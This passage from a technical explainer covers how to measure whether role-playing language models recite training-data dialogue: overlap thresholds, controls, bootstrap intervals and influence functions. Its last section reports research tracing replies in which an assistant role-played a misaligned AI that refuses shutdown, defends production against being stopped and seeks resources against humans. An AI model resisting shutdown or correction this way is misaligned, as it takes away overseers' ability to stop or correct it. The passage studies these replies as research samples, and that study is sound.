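Suppose the whole reply is "the harbour lights before you do this", and only the first three of its seven words match the corpus. That is 43% of the words. With the invented word frequencies used earlier for these two phrases, the matching words make up 55% of the total weight.

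Weighting by single words ignores their order, which is a serious weakness for dialogue. "To be or not to be" is made of some of the most common words in English, so it would score as ordinary text. Many famous lines are also made of common words, so a weighted rate may miss the copying that a role-play study is meant to find. The weighted rate works better as a second figure beside the unweighted rate, or as a way to choose which spans to read first.

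### Duplicate counts

The number of copies in the corpus also helps to interpret a match. Pythia-12B generated a 64-token stretch of the Apache software licence that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. This match is certainly not a coincidence, but it gives no information about the character. A short span with a high count is usually a stock phrase, while a 25-token speech with a high count could come from a famous scene, which the model is more likely to have memorised.

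The count depends on how much of the span the researcher looks up. In half of Comma's unprompted replies with a match of 50 tokens or more, the entire longest span occurred only once. But when Barmina and colleagues counted only the first 50 tokens of each span, just 18% occurred once. A match often begins in widely copied text and continues into words that only one copy contains. For dialogue, this means counting the line without the "she said" that follows it in one document.

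Excluding all duplicated text can remove obscure text too. When OLMo 3 was given no prompt, 41.4% of its replies had a match of at least 50 tokens. Counting only text with fewer than ten copies reduced this to 30.0%, and counting only text with a single copy reduced it to 0.4%. Copies in Dolma 3 are often in nearly identical documents next to each other, so even obscure text seldom occurs exactly once. It is safer to group near-identical documents and report how many groups contain the matched text.

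### A worked rate

All the numbers in this example are invented. HAL's reply is 120 tokens long and has separate matching spans of 26, 9 and 7 tokens. The control, Orrin's reply to the same scene, is also 120 tokens long and has separate matching spans of 9, 8 and 7 tokens.

At a threshold of 7 tokens, all the spans count. HAL's rate is $(26+9+7)/120 = 35\%$ and Orrin's is $(9+8+7)/120 = 20\%$. Raising the threshold excludes the shorter spans.

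| Minimum span length | HAL | Orrin | Difference in percentage points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 35.0% | 20.0% | 15.0 |
| 8 | 29.2% | 14.2% | 15.0 |
| 9 | 29.2% | 7.5% | 21.7 |
| 10 | 21.7% | 0% | 21.7 |
| 25 | 21.7% | 0% | 21.7 |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

HAL's rate is highest at 7 tokens, but reporting only that rate would exaggerate the copying, because Orrin's rate is also highest there and most of HAL's short matches are probably ordinary English. At 25 tokens, HAL's rate is lower but the difference from the control is larger. At 50 tokens, the one interesting span no longer counts as a match, so reporting only that rate would miss the copying.

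Cooper and colleagues found a similar pattern when they subtracted the rate for unseen text from the rate for training text. They used the model's probability for each continuation and allowed about 0.1% false positives. The difference was 2.64% for 50-token continuations and 1.06% for 10-token ones, although the raw rates were far higher for the short continuations.

The researcher then has to read the matched 26-token span. If it is HAL's speech from the film, the 21.7% is overlap with canonical dialogue. If it is a website's cookie notice, which a model might add after a scene ends, the rate for dialogue at this threshold is zero. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of match avoids mixing the two.

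Different definitions can also give very different figures for the same reply. Merrill and colleagues count runs instead of tokens. A 120-token reply contains 96 runs of 25 tokens, and a 26-token match covers only two of them, so the overlap at 25 tokens is 2.1% by their method and 21.7% when counting tokens. Both figures are correct, but they can't be compared with each other.

The overlap rate for a set of replies can be either the average of their individual rates or a pooled rate, which is all matching tokens divided by all tokens. Suppose one reply has 10 tokens, all of which match, and another has 190, none of which do. The average is 50%, but the pooled rate is 5%. The average describes a typical turn, while the pooled rate measures how much of the text matches. Both are worth reporting because role-play turns vary so much in length.

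### Testing one reply against the controls

A researcher may also want to know whether a single reply is unusual. Cooper and colleagues developed a test that compares a candidate's score with the scores of $N$ controls:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate}}{N+1}$$

Earlier work scores each text by the probability the model assigns to it. A role-play study could instead use the length of the longest matching span, with the invented character's replies as controls. If none of 199 Orrin replies has a match of 26 tokens or more, HAL's reply ranks in the top $1/200$, or 0.5%. If three of them do, it ranks in the top $4/200$, or 2%.

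The test is valid only if HAL's replies would score like Orrin's when the model copied nothing. Their replies should therefore have similar lengths, and the researcher should use one reply per prompt, because replies to the same prompt resemble each other. Even if none of the replies contained copied dialogue, testing a thousand of them with a cutoff of 0.5% would produce about five false alarms.

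Controls that contain copied text make the test stricter. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a later book by the same author, and found that the newer book repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven". They removed quotations from the control after confirming that the quoted text was older. Orrin may likewise quote a famous film computer, and the researcher can remove such lines from the controls if the source is clear. But removing every long match from the controls would guarantee the result.

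For the same reason, the researcher should choose the thresholds before seeing HAL's results. The table of invented rates has a row to support almost any conclusion.

### Uncertainty across characters and prompts

The ten replies to a prompt are not independent, because if the prompt leads into a famous speech, most of them may recite it. Barmina and colleagues allow for this with a bootstrap. They draw prompts at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original study, and include all ten replies each time a prompt is drawn. They then recalculate the rate. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the rates as the uncertainty interval.

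In a study with many characters, prompts about the same character also resemble each other. The researcher can therefore draw characters first and then prompts within each character, keeping all the replies to each prompt together.

This can make a large difference. In another invented example, 20 characters each produce 100 replies, and 50 of the 2,000 replies contain a long match, a rate of 2.5%. If we treated the replies as independent, the 95% interval would run from about 1.8% to 3.2%. But suppose all 50 matches come from HAL. When we repeatedly draw 20 characters with replacement, HAL is missing from about 36% of the samples and occasionally appears three times in one. The interval is then 0% to 7.5%, even without redrawing the prompts. We can learn a lot about HAL from these data, but very little about how often a typical character recites.

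When HAL and Orrin play the same scenes, the researcher should resample whole scenes, keeping the two characters' results paired, and calculate the difference between their rates each time. Pairing removes variation that comes from the scene itself. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, chance variation between scenes is unlikely to explain the gap. In a study of HAL alone, the researcher can resample only the prompts, and the result applies only to HAL.

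The bootstrap fails when there are no matches. Every redrawn sample also contains none, so the interval runs from zero to zero, as it does in several of Barmina and colleagues' results for long full matches. If none of 200 independent prompts produces a match, the upper 95% limit is about $3/200$ by a common rule of thumb, so up to 1.5% of similar prompts could still produce a copied line.

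## What measured overlap rates show about copied dialogue

Nobody appears to have published a study that traces role-played lines through a model's full training corpus, although a search could easily miss recent work. The evidence on copied dialogue is therefore indirect. It comes from models that continued sentences, wrote stories or answered everyday requests, and each of these tasks differs from role-play in ways that could raise or lower the overlap rate.

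### Long matches in 200,000 replies

The closest measurement comes from PropMe, a test that Barmina and colleagues designed to compare how much training text a model reproduces in ordinary use with how much it can reproduce. They gave Comma, DFM Decoder and OLMo 3 32B five kinds of prompt: an empty prompt, one common word such as "The", an everyday sentence, a sentence from a source close to the training data, and the first 50 tokens of a training document. They compared DFM Decoder's replies with two corpora and each other model's replies with one, making four pairings of model and corpus. They traced 10,000 replies for each pairing and kind of prompt, or 200,000 in all.

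The table gives the share of replies with a match of at least 50 tokens, leaving out loops.

| Prompt | Comma, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Danish corpus | OLMo 3, Dolma 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Sentence close to the training data | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
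| Opening of a training document | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

Prompting with sentences close to the training data produced a long match about two to seven times as often as prompting with everyday sentences. DFM Decoder's match rate without a prompt is low, at 1.9%, because the model mostly wrote Danish.

A role-play prompt is probably most like the two kinds of sentence, so a rough guess is that about 1% to 3% of role-played replies would contain a long match. For the English corpora, the sentences close to the training data came from company filings, trade documents, old newspapers, PDFs, web pages and new Wikipedia articles, and a filter for educational quality removed more than half of each source. Few of these sentences can have come from fiction.

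For single lines such as Orrin's plea, the rates at 20 tokens are a better guide, and they are far higher. Matches of at least 20 tokens appeared in 7.7% to 15.1% of replies after an everyday sentence and in 12.6% to 21.4% after a sentence close to the training data. Barmina and colleagues had no baseline of new text at the same length, so we don't know how many of these shorter matches are coincidences or stock phrases.

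### What the models copied

Most of the long matches produced without a prompt were unrelated to conversation. Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 OLMo 3 replies from this condition, and 72 were coding exercises or other code. About half of Comma's were licences and code, and many of the rest were templated web pages. Prompting with sentences close to the training data often produced boilerplate from the same genre, such as an open-access licence after a sentence from an academic text. A role-play prompt might similarly produce, for example, a fan fiction disclaimer.

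Everyday sentences led into Bible passages, reading-comprehension texts and loops. A preacher persona could presumably produce matches like these much more often than a ship's computer persona.

Barmina and colleagues sorted the long matches into loops, code, licences and everything else. The last group contains 77 of the 94 long matches they inspected from OLMo 3's replies to everyday sentences. Any copied dialogue would be in that group, together with scripture and web templates, so even for ordinary prompts these figures don't measure how often a model recites a character's lines.

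The 41.4% overlap rate for OLMo 3 is a particularly bad guide to role-play. About 82% of the model's unprompted replies looked like code, and the rate among the rest was 8.7%. Leaving out code barely changes the rate for everyday sentences, from 0.8% to 0.7%.

All three are base models, and Barmina and colleagues warn that post-training could change the rate in either direction.

### Earlier comparisons with human writing

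Earlier studies asked whether models repeat existing text more than people do. Merrill and colleagues found more ten-token matches in Pythia's output than in new human writing. They also examined the effect of model size by measuring, at each token of a text, the longest stretch ending there that occurs in the Pile. The average was 4.74 tokens for human writing newer than the Pile, 4.18 for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) and 6.19 for the largest (12 billion). The three smallest models scored below the human writing and the five largest above it.

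OLMo 3, with 32 billion parameters, and Comma, with 7 billion, have almost the same rate of long matches after everyday sentences. This doesn't fit the earlier pattern, by which larger models should recite more. But the two models also had different training data, so the result is weak evidence against an effect of size.

The average match lengths differ by only a token or two because most text in any source consists of short, common phrases. The longest matches differ much more, at 66 tokens in the human writing and 376 in the largest Pythia model's output.

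*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) proposes a broader measure, the Creativity Index, based on how much of a text someone could rebuild from snippets found on the web. The search also accepts near-verbatim matches, so it might catch a copy of Orrin's plea with the name changed. But someone could rebuild a reply from dozens of short snippets even if the model had copied none of them, so a low index is much weaker evidence of recitation than one long match with a script.

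*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* tested chat models, which makes it closer to how people role-play. Aerni and colleagues gave 3,696 ordinary writing requests to 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Depending on the model, an average of 7% to 15% of the output text was inside a 50-character match with a web snapshot. The rates were similar in more than 72,000 real chatbot conversations, which presumably include some role-play, but the study's overall rates don't separate it from other uses. Current models may have different rates.

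Most of these matches are too short to count as a copied speech. Orrin's plea is 107 characters long, and only about 2.5% of the models' texts contained a match of at least 100 characters. About 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. Prompts that asked for creativity reduced the average overlap but didn't prevent occasional very long matches.

Aerni and colleagues also compared the models with people who had written on the same subjects. The typical human short story, explanation or film review had no 50-character match. In stories and explanations, the models' average overlap was higher than the human average. In film reviews, the human average was over 7% because some reviewers had plagiarised.

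One of their comparisons resembles the one between HAL and Orrin. They asked models for news articles about real events from before and after the models' training cutoff. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which the training data could have covered. Articles about the later events still overlapped with the web because news stories share so much wording. If role-play worked the same way, Orrin would produce about half as much overlap as HAL, even with no lines to recite. But news writing is much more formulaic than dialogue, so the ratio could be quite different.

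### Stories, poems and the effect of chat training

No study seems to give a separate rate for dialogue, but a few give rates for fiction. Aerni and colleagues asked models to write short stories from prompts on a Reddit fiction forum, and half of the stories contained no 50-character match with the web. But half of the fictional travel blog posts the models wrote had more than 5% of their text in such matches. Overlap depends heavily on the form of the writing, so a persona who talks like a travel blogger may overlap more than one who talks like a science-fiction computer.

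In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B and its chat version, OLMo-7B-Instruct, to complete a very simple story from its first line and to write single lines of poetry. They then searched the models' own training data for each six-token sequence in the outputs. The table gives the share of sequences that did not occur there, with the example answers from the two datasets for comparison.

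| Text | Stories | Lines of poetry |
|---|---:|---:|
| Example answers | 64.1% | 46.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 61.9% | 56.9% |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 68.0% | 86.6% |

The base model's stories had about as many matching runs as the example answers, and its lines of poetry had fewer. These results show no sign that asking for fiction makes a model copy more. But six tokens is about the length of a chance match, and a model could reproduce a 25-token speech in one story out of fifty without noticeably changing these figures.

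The chat model's output overlapped less than the base model's in both tasks. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that *AI as Humanity's Salieri* found the opposite, with a lower Creativity Index after training on human preferences. They suggest the difference could come from the text each study searched, because the Creativity Index compares outputs with the web and not with the model's own training data. They also compared only one base model with one chat model, and only for very short runs. Whether post-training makes a model recite more or fewer film lines is still unknown.

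Sampling temperature may matter less for chat models than it did for Pythia. Aerni and colleagues found that it had a negligible effect on the chat models they tested.

### Famous books and catchphrases

Researchers, including Ahmed and colleagues, have recovered long passages of some books from some models. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports a near-exact copy of an entire novel from one open-weight model. A copy of a novel includes its dialogue, so that model can reproduce the characters' lines.

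A model won't necessarily recite passages it has memorised from a book when a user asks it to play one of the characters. Researchers studying memorisation usually try to find copied text, whereas role-play with an invented scene is unlikely to prompt the model to continue the book. The results on books show that recitation is possible for some characters, but they don't measure how common it is.

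Models seem much more likely to reproduce a passage that occurs many times in the corpus. When Barmina and colleagues gave Comma the opening of a training document, it reproduced the next 50 tokens 0.9% of the time if the passage occurred once in the corpus, and 48.5% of the time if it occurred at least ten times. Only 26 passages were in the second group, so the 48.5% is imprecise. For OLMo 3, the rate rose from 0.2% for single copies to 2.8% for ten or more. How much HAL's fame raises the rate will therefore depend on the model.

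A model that plays a character well will also copy some short phrases, because users expect them. *RoleLLM* (2023), which presents methods for improving role-play in models, includes a character's catchphrases among the things a good imitation should contain, such as a pirate's "matey" and "ahoy".

No useful length threshold would pick out phrases this short. A better approach is to list the character's catchphrases in advance and count how often each appears in HAL's replies and in Orrin's.

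### Characters who leave the published plot

A model's characters can also act differently from those in the source. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories between about half and 70% of the way through and turned the main characters into personas with traits, memories, relationships and goals. A model then played all the main characters from that point, while other models ran the rest of the story world. Six models each replayed all 40 stories, for 240 replays in total.

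A judge model scored the replays and the original stories for mood, plot intensity, warmth between the characters and progress toward resolving the central conflict. For all six models, the replays scored lower than the originals on all four measures. The human authors resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 stories, but only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. In one script, a man offers a secretary a deal that would save her cousin. In the original, she accepts, and two years later they are engaged. In all six replays, she neither accepts nor refuses.

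The researchers then checked how much the personas affected this. They had the model choose again without the persona at each of 3,846 decision points. A judge model rated how forceful each action was on a five-step scale, from giving way to crossing a line, for example by theft or threats. They analysed the 2,824 decision points where the character had stayed recognisable in interviews. At about three-quarters of these, the model's choice without the persona was one the persona would accept. When it wasn't, the model was more often too cautious for the character than too bold.

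This is evidence about plot, which can vary independently of wording. HAL could talk the astronaut out of disconnecting him, which doesn't happen in the film, while reciting half of his speeches from the script. Or he could lose as he does in the film but say everything in new words. The action labels wouldn't show whether the wording was copied in either case, because two speeches can have the same label without sharing a phrase.

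*ANIMASK* also couldn't have tested recitation, because Zhang and colleagues kept only stories that none of the six models could continue or identify. Twenty were English short stories from 2026 magazines, and twenty were unpublished Chinese scripts. A model can't recite lines from a story it has never learned, so a departure from the original plot is no evidence that models avoid reciting.

Similar changes in characters' behaviour across 40 unrelated and unfamiliar stories are hard to explain by copying from particular documents. They look much more like a general habit of the models, and Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the models' default dispositions. If Orrin waits quietly for the captain to switch him off, a chatbot's usual caution may explain this better than anything in fiction about ship's computers. But each model replayed each story only once, and the models that ran the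 story worlds may have contributed some of the caution.

### High, low and zero rates

Suppose that 30% of HAL's tokens in the disconnection scene lie in matches of at least 25 tokens, compared with 1% of Orrin's. If the matches are HAL's speeches from the film, the model recites a good deal of this scene. For those stretches, we need not suppose that the model invented a plea in HAL's style or worked out what would persuade the astronaut.

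We can't extend this to everything HAL says, because the other 70% of the scene and all of his conversation in the seaside hotel may be new. The result also wouldn't show that the model can't imitate HAL, since reciting the script may be the easiest way to continue a famous scene.

The lines may also have come from the prompt. *ChatHaruhi* (2023) describes a role-play system that puts a character's classic dialogue into the prompt to help the model stay in character. Aerni and colleagues account for such copying by subtracting from each match the longest stretch it shares with the prompt. Copying is a particular concern in tests of commercial role-play services, because their hidden prompts may contain dialogue that the researcher can't see.

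A low rate means that little of the text is a word-for-word copy at the chosen length, but it can still hide an important line. If HAL recites a single 15-token line in a conversation of 2,000 tokens, the line adds 0.75 percentage points to the overlap rate at a threshold of 15 tokens and nothing at 25. That line may still be why the conversation sounds so much like the film. To find out whether a particular speech is copied, we have to search for that speech.

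A low overlap rate also does not by itself show that text is creative. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether unusual wording indicates creativity in fiction by people and by two OLMo models. They had 26 professional writers rate short expressions, and used the models' training corpora to estimate how unusual each sequence of words was. An expression counted as creative if a writer found it original, sensible in itself and suited to its context. About 91% of the ratings for the most unusual quarter of expressions did not meet this standard.

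Writers judged some quite ordinary sequences of words to be creative. One chose "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a human-written story, as a creative way to show emotional distance. The line could easily be dialogue, and its wording is among the least unusual in the dataset. Overall, about a quarter of the creative expressions were less unusual than average.

Saakyan and colleagues found that more unusual wording in the OLMo models' fiction was less likely to fit its context, but they found no such relationship in the human writing. So if Orrin's replies have very few matches, the model may be writing good new dialogue or writing awkwardly, and we would have to read the replies to find out.

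A rate of zero is the easiest to over-interpret. It rules out only literal copies from the corpus searched, as a failed search for one line does. It also shows that the model tends not to recite, but only if the model could have recited something.

The PropMe score of Barmina and colleagues is useful for this. Let $f_p$ be the rate of copying in ordinary use and $f_c$ the rate when the prompts are designed to produce copying. The score is

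$$\text{PM} = \frac{f_p}{f_p + f_c}$$

A score of 0.5 means the model copies as much in ordinary use as when given the opening of a training document, and a lower score means it copies less in ordinary use. For 50-token matches, scores for the two kinds of sentence prompt ranged from 0.035 to 0.220. OLMo 3 scored 0.821 without a prompt because it copied much more than when given the opening of a training document.

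Suppose a model completes 40% of HAL's speeches from their opening words but recites none of them in 1,000 role-played replies. Its score is zero, which is good evidence that it tends not to recite in role-play, because it has memorised many of the speeches and didn't use them. Barmina and colleagues also give a score of zero to a model that can't complete any of the speeches, but that zero isn't evidence of what the model would do with lines it had memorised. They therefore always report the completion and recitation rates alongside the score.

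The unpublished scripts from *ANIMASK* would raise the same problem. Their dialogue should not be in OLMo 3's training data, so if a researcher had the model play the scripts' characters, the lack of long matches with the original dialogue would be guaranteed in advance.

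## Gradient-based attribution of role-play

Gradient-based attribution can find documents that shaped Orrin's reply but don't share its wording. It scores each training document by how much training on it would change the probability the model assigns to the reply. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used this approach to trace replies in which an AI assistant refused to be shut down or planned to mass-produce paperclips. Their results are the most direct evidence that this kind of role-play comes from abstract imitation.

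### How influence functions work

Grosse and colleagues used influence functions, a technique from statistics that estimates how a model would change if its training data contained one more copy of a document. The calculation uses the loss on a text, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so a lower loss means a more probable text. For a role-played reply, the loss includes only the reply's tokens, with the prompt as context.

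Gradient-based attribution starts with the gradients of the reply's loss and the document's loss. Each gradient lists, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. If the two gradients are similar, changing the parameters slightly to make the document more probable will also make the reply more probable.

Comparing gradients isn't enough, because some parameters are harder to move than others. If many training documents depend on a parameter, moving it to suit one document makes the model worse at predicting the rest. The Hessian, $H$, captures this by describing how sharply the average training loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their trained values. It is a table with a row and a column for every parameter.

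Now give the document a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in training. Before the change, the average loss is at a minimum, so its gradient is zero. If the parameters shift by $\Delta\theta$, the gradient becomes roughly $H\Delta\theta + \epsilon\, g_{\text{doc}}$, which must also be zero at the new minimum. The shift is therefore

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} g_{\text{doc}}$$

Multiplying this shift by the reply's gradient gives the change in the reply's loss. The influence is the amount by which that loss falls, per unit of extra weight:

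$$\mathcal{I}(\text{doc}, \text{reply}) = g_{\text{reply}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, g_{\text{doc}}$$

Here $g_{\text{reply}}$ and $g_{\text{doc}}$ are the two gradients and $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian. The symbol $\top$ means we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. One extra copy of a document in a corpus of $N$ documents corresponds to a weight of $1/N$.

A toy model with two parameters shows why the Hessian matters. One parameter affects stock phrases, and the other affects how threatened machines behave in the model's output. Parameters in real models don't have such clear meanings. The loss has a curvature of 8 along the stock-phrase parameter and 0.5 along the other. The parameters don't interact, so applying $H^{-1}$ divides each entry of a gradient by the corresponding curvature. Orrin's reply has the gradient $(4, 1)$.

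| Document | Gradient | Without the Hessian | With the Hessian |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Company history containing "for eleven years" | $(4, 0)$ | $4 \times 4 + 1 \times 0 = 16$ | $16/8 + 0/0.5 = 2$ |
| Story about a robot that begs for its life | $(1, 3)$ | $4 \times 1 + 1 \times 3 = 7$ | $4/8 + 3/0.5 = 6.5$ |

The company history ranks first without the Hessian because it shares a phrase with the reply. Including the Hessian moves the robot story to first place, because one more document can barely change how the model uses stock phrases. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, another copy of the robot story would lower the reply's loss by $6.5/1{,}000$, making the reply about 0.65% more probable.

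### The EK-FAC approximation

The largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied has 52 billion parameters, so its Hessian has about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, far too many to store. They approximated it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

EK-FAC treats each layer separately, as if parameters in different layers didn't interact. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs. This lets two small tables, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, approximate one enormous table. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million parameters, so its full table would have 16 trillion entries, while the two small tables have 17 million in total.

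The small tables give a set of directions in which the layer's parameters can move and a rough estimate of the curvature in each. EK-FAC keeps the directions but remeasures the curvature from sampled gradients, which adds another 4 million numbers in this example. In the toy model, these measurements would be the 8 and the 0.5.

Researchers have to fit EK-FAC only once per model, but they still need a gradient for every document they want to score. Computing these gradients for an entire corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues reduced the computation in two ways. In some searches, they scored only the 10,000 training sequences that shared the most words with the prompt and reply, according to a variant of BM25 that they call TF-IDF. In others, they scanned unfiltered text and used each training gradient for dozens of replies at once. These scans covered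 at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens.

### What the score estimates

The formula assumes training has reached an exact minimum. In practice, developers stop earlier, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions, which makes the inverse Hessian hard to interpret. Grosse and colleagues therefore use $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}$ instead of $H^{-1}$. $G$ is a version of the Hessian with no downward curvature, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse stable.

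This substitution also changes what the score means. It now approximates the solution to a different problem, which starts from the finished model's parameters $\theta^s$:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon\, \mathcal{L}(\text{doc}, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

$D_i$ measures how far the model's predictions on training example $i$ have moved from those of the finished model, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the document. The solution makes the document more probable while changing the model's other predictions and its parameters as little as possible. The score is therefore a local estimate of how the finished model would react to a small nudge. A model trained from scratch without the document could differ in ways the score doesn't capture.

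Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against this local response on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as a standard method that takes far longer. They didn't check it by retraining a language model, because that would have taken too much compute.

Removing one document and retraining is also an imperfect standard. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the result is very sensitive to randomness in training and can miss the effects of groups of documents, such as the many copies of a reprinted speech.

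### The shutdown, paperclips and superintelligent replies

Grosse and colleagues examined three replies in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant played a misaligned AI. In the shutdown reply, a user says an experiment is over and asks the assistant to consent to being shut down. It refuses, saying it enjoys living and learning. In the paperclips reply, the user asks for a production plan and tells the assistant to think like a superintelligent agent. The plan includes defending the factory against attempts to stop production. In the superintelligent reply, the user only asks about the assistant's goals, and it says it wants to gain resources and defend itself against humans.

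They scored training sequences for these replies with four models. The results for the smallest and the largest were very different.

| Reply | Influential sequences, 810 million parameters | Influential sequences, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | A history of the Anglican Church in America; an article on an Israeli coalition government | A scene with the computer Hal; a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert |
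| Paperclips | The word "paper" repeated over and over | An article on AI systems that hide their abilities to protect themselves |
| Superintelligent | A jumble of text about *Minecraft* servers | An article on a coffee-fetching robot that disables its own off switch |

The smaller model's results look much like those of a search for short exact matches. Its top ten sequences for the shutdown reply all contain phrases from the query, such as "continue existing" and "as long as", but have little or nothing to do with its meaning. The *Minecraft* text describes a game in which players gather resources, survive and defend themselves against "other hostile players", while the reply mentions "other hostile agents". That is closer to the reply's wording than anything in the larger model's article about the robot.

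For the 52-billion-parameter model, the highest-ranked sequence for the shutdown reply comes from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010*, the sequel to *2001*. A spacecraft's crew is about to leave the computer Hal behind. Hal says he is sorry they can't stay and asks why, while a crew member with his hand near the cutoff switch thinks Hal is lonely. Grosse and colleagues describe Hal as pleading with the crew to stay, which seems a little strong for this passage. The passage shares almost no wording with the reply, although Hal does say he enjoys working with human beings.

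Their top ten for this reply also includes a chatbot's scripted answers about its emotions and a story in which a home assistant won't let its owner go out for a takeaway. The assistant says, "I'm sorry, Sam. I can't let you do that." This is HAL's refusal from the film, slightly reworded by a human writer and with the name changed. Some sequences in the list don't fit the theme. One is about a car dealer who was never paid for a truck, and another is a political argument about jihadist movements.

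Readers can find a link between almost any two texts, which makes such lists hard to judge. Grosse and colleagues asked paid workers to describe how the top sequences for seven queries related to each query, and the workers found most of them relevant. But the instructions told the workers that the excerpts may have influenced the chatbot. One worker suggested that an article on photography was related to a physics question about firing a bullet because photographers take "shots". The difference between the two models is more convincing, because the same readers could find far less meaning in the smaller model's lists for the same replies.

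### From missing copies to abstract imitation

Grosse and colleagues found no training sequence containing a sentence nearly identical to one in the role-played replies. They argue they probably would have found one if it existed, because the word-overlap filter favours text that shares words with the reply. They conclude that the models were imitating at a high level of abstraction instead of copying strings of tokens.

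The filter favours copies, especially of sentences with rare words. But its score ignores word order and adds up the importance of all the words a passage shares with the query, so passages that share more of the query's rarer words could displace a famous line made of common ones. In the shutdown example, "experiment" and "consent" would raise the scores of texts about medical research, and enough of these could displace a story that contains just one sentence of the reply.

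The unfiltered scans don't have this problem, but they covered only a fraction of the corpus. If a scan covers a random 1% of a corpus, it has a 99% chance of missing a line that occurs once. The chance is still 37% for a line that occurs 100 times in unrelated places, but less than 1% for one that occurs 500 times. The scans are therefore good evidence against copying from widely repeated text but poor evidence against copying from a single obscure story. This gap is less serious because models are less likely to memorise a line that appears only once in their training data.

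They also tested whether their method can detect copying. They gave the models the beginnings of six famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address, the first line of *Anna Karenina* and Hamlet's soliloquy, and scored unfiltered training text for the continuations. The top 100 sequences for each passage all contained a nearly identical copy. This shows that the method finds copies of very famous text. A harder test would use a line that the model can complete but that occurs only a few times in the corpus.

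The memorisation test also shows that a high score does not indicate copying. Grosse and colleagues scale their scores so that a score of 1 means one more copy of the sequence would make the reply about 2.7 times as probable. The top sequence for the *Anna Karenina* line contained the exact sentence but scored only 0.009, while an article about AI that shared no sentence with the paperclips reply scored 0.075. The *Anna Karenina* score is probably low because the model was already almost certain of Tolstoy's words, so one more copy would hardly raise their probability.

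Another possible problem is that they set aside sequences whose influence was concentrated in a very small number of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. This could in principle hide short copied phrases. They measured concentration as the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert a \rVert_2}{\lVert a \rVert_1} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sum_t |a_t|}$$

where $a_t$ is the influence of token $t$, and excluded sequences with a ratio above $2/3$. If $k$ tokens share the influence equally, the ratio is $1/\sqrt{k}$. Only sequences in which one or two tokens have nearly all the influence exceed the limit. A copied ten-token line would have a ratio of about 0.32 and stay in the results.

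The best evidence for abstraction comes from a translation test, which doesn't depend on the search for copies. Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown prompt and reply into Korean and Turkish, then rescored the ten English sequences that had most influenced the original. These sequences had almost no influence on the translations for the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. An English story can't supply the wording of a Korean reply, so whatever the larger models learned from it must be more general than its words.

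The layers involved support the same conclusion. For a memorised quotation such as Tolstoy's line, the influence was mostly in the upper layers, close to the output, while for role-played replies it was typically greatest in the middle layers. When the researchers counted only the upper layers for the superintelligent reply, the most influential sequence was about business management and shared the phrase "survive and thrive" with the reply. When they counted only the middle layers, it was the article about the off switch. A single reply can apparently draw on stock wording from one document and an idea from another.

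No single document explains these replies. Scores above 0.1 were rare for the 52-billion-parameter model, and a score of 0.1 means another copy of the document would make the reply only about 11% more probable. It would therefore be wrong to say the shutdown reply came from Clarke's novel, even though a scene from it ranks first.

### The evidence against planning

Grosse and colleagues also treat their results as weak evidence against planning. They argue that if the assistant had worked out that refusing shutdown would serve some goal, training sequences about complex plans might appear among the most influential, but they found none there. Imitation explains the replies, so they see no need to assume planning as well.

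They acknowledge a gap in this argument. A model could learn to plan from a huge number of examples that each contribute a little, and then no single example would reach the top of the list. This seems serious, because any general skill would probably produce the same result.

 

The influential articles make the question harder. The one about the coffee-fetching robot describes a machine that resists being switched off and explains that it does so because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. A model could learn from this article only that such machines resist, or it could learn the reasoning and apply it to new goals. The article's influence score would not distinguish between these.

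Influence functions are also poorly suited to detecting how a model learned to plan. They use a linear approximation of how the model responds to small changes in its parameters. Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss changes that require many parts of a model to develop together, such as the formation of complex circuits. If planning depends on such circuits, the documents that produced it might never receive high scores.

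In 2023, they considered it rather implausible that a role-playing model would plan in detail. Models have become far more capable, so we can't assume this judgement applies to a current model that plays Orrin.

### Pretrained weights, MLP layers and word order

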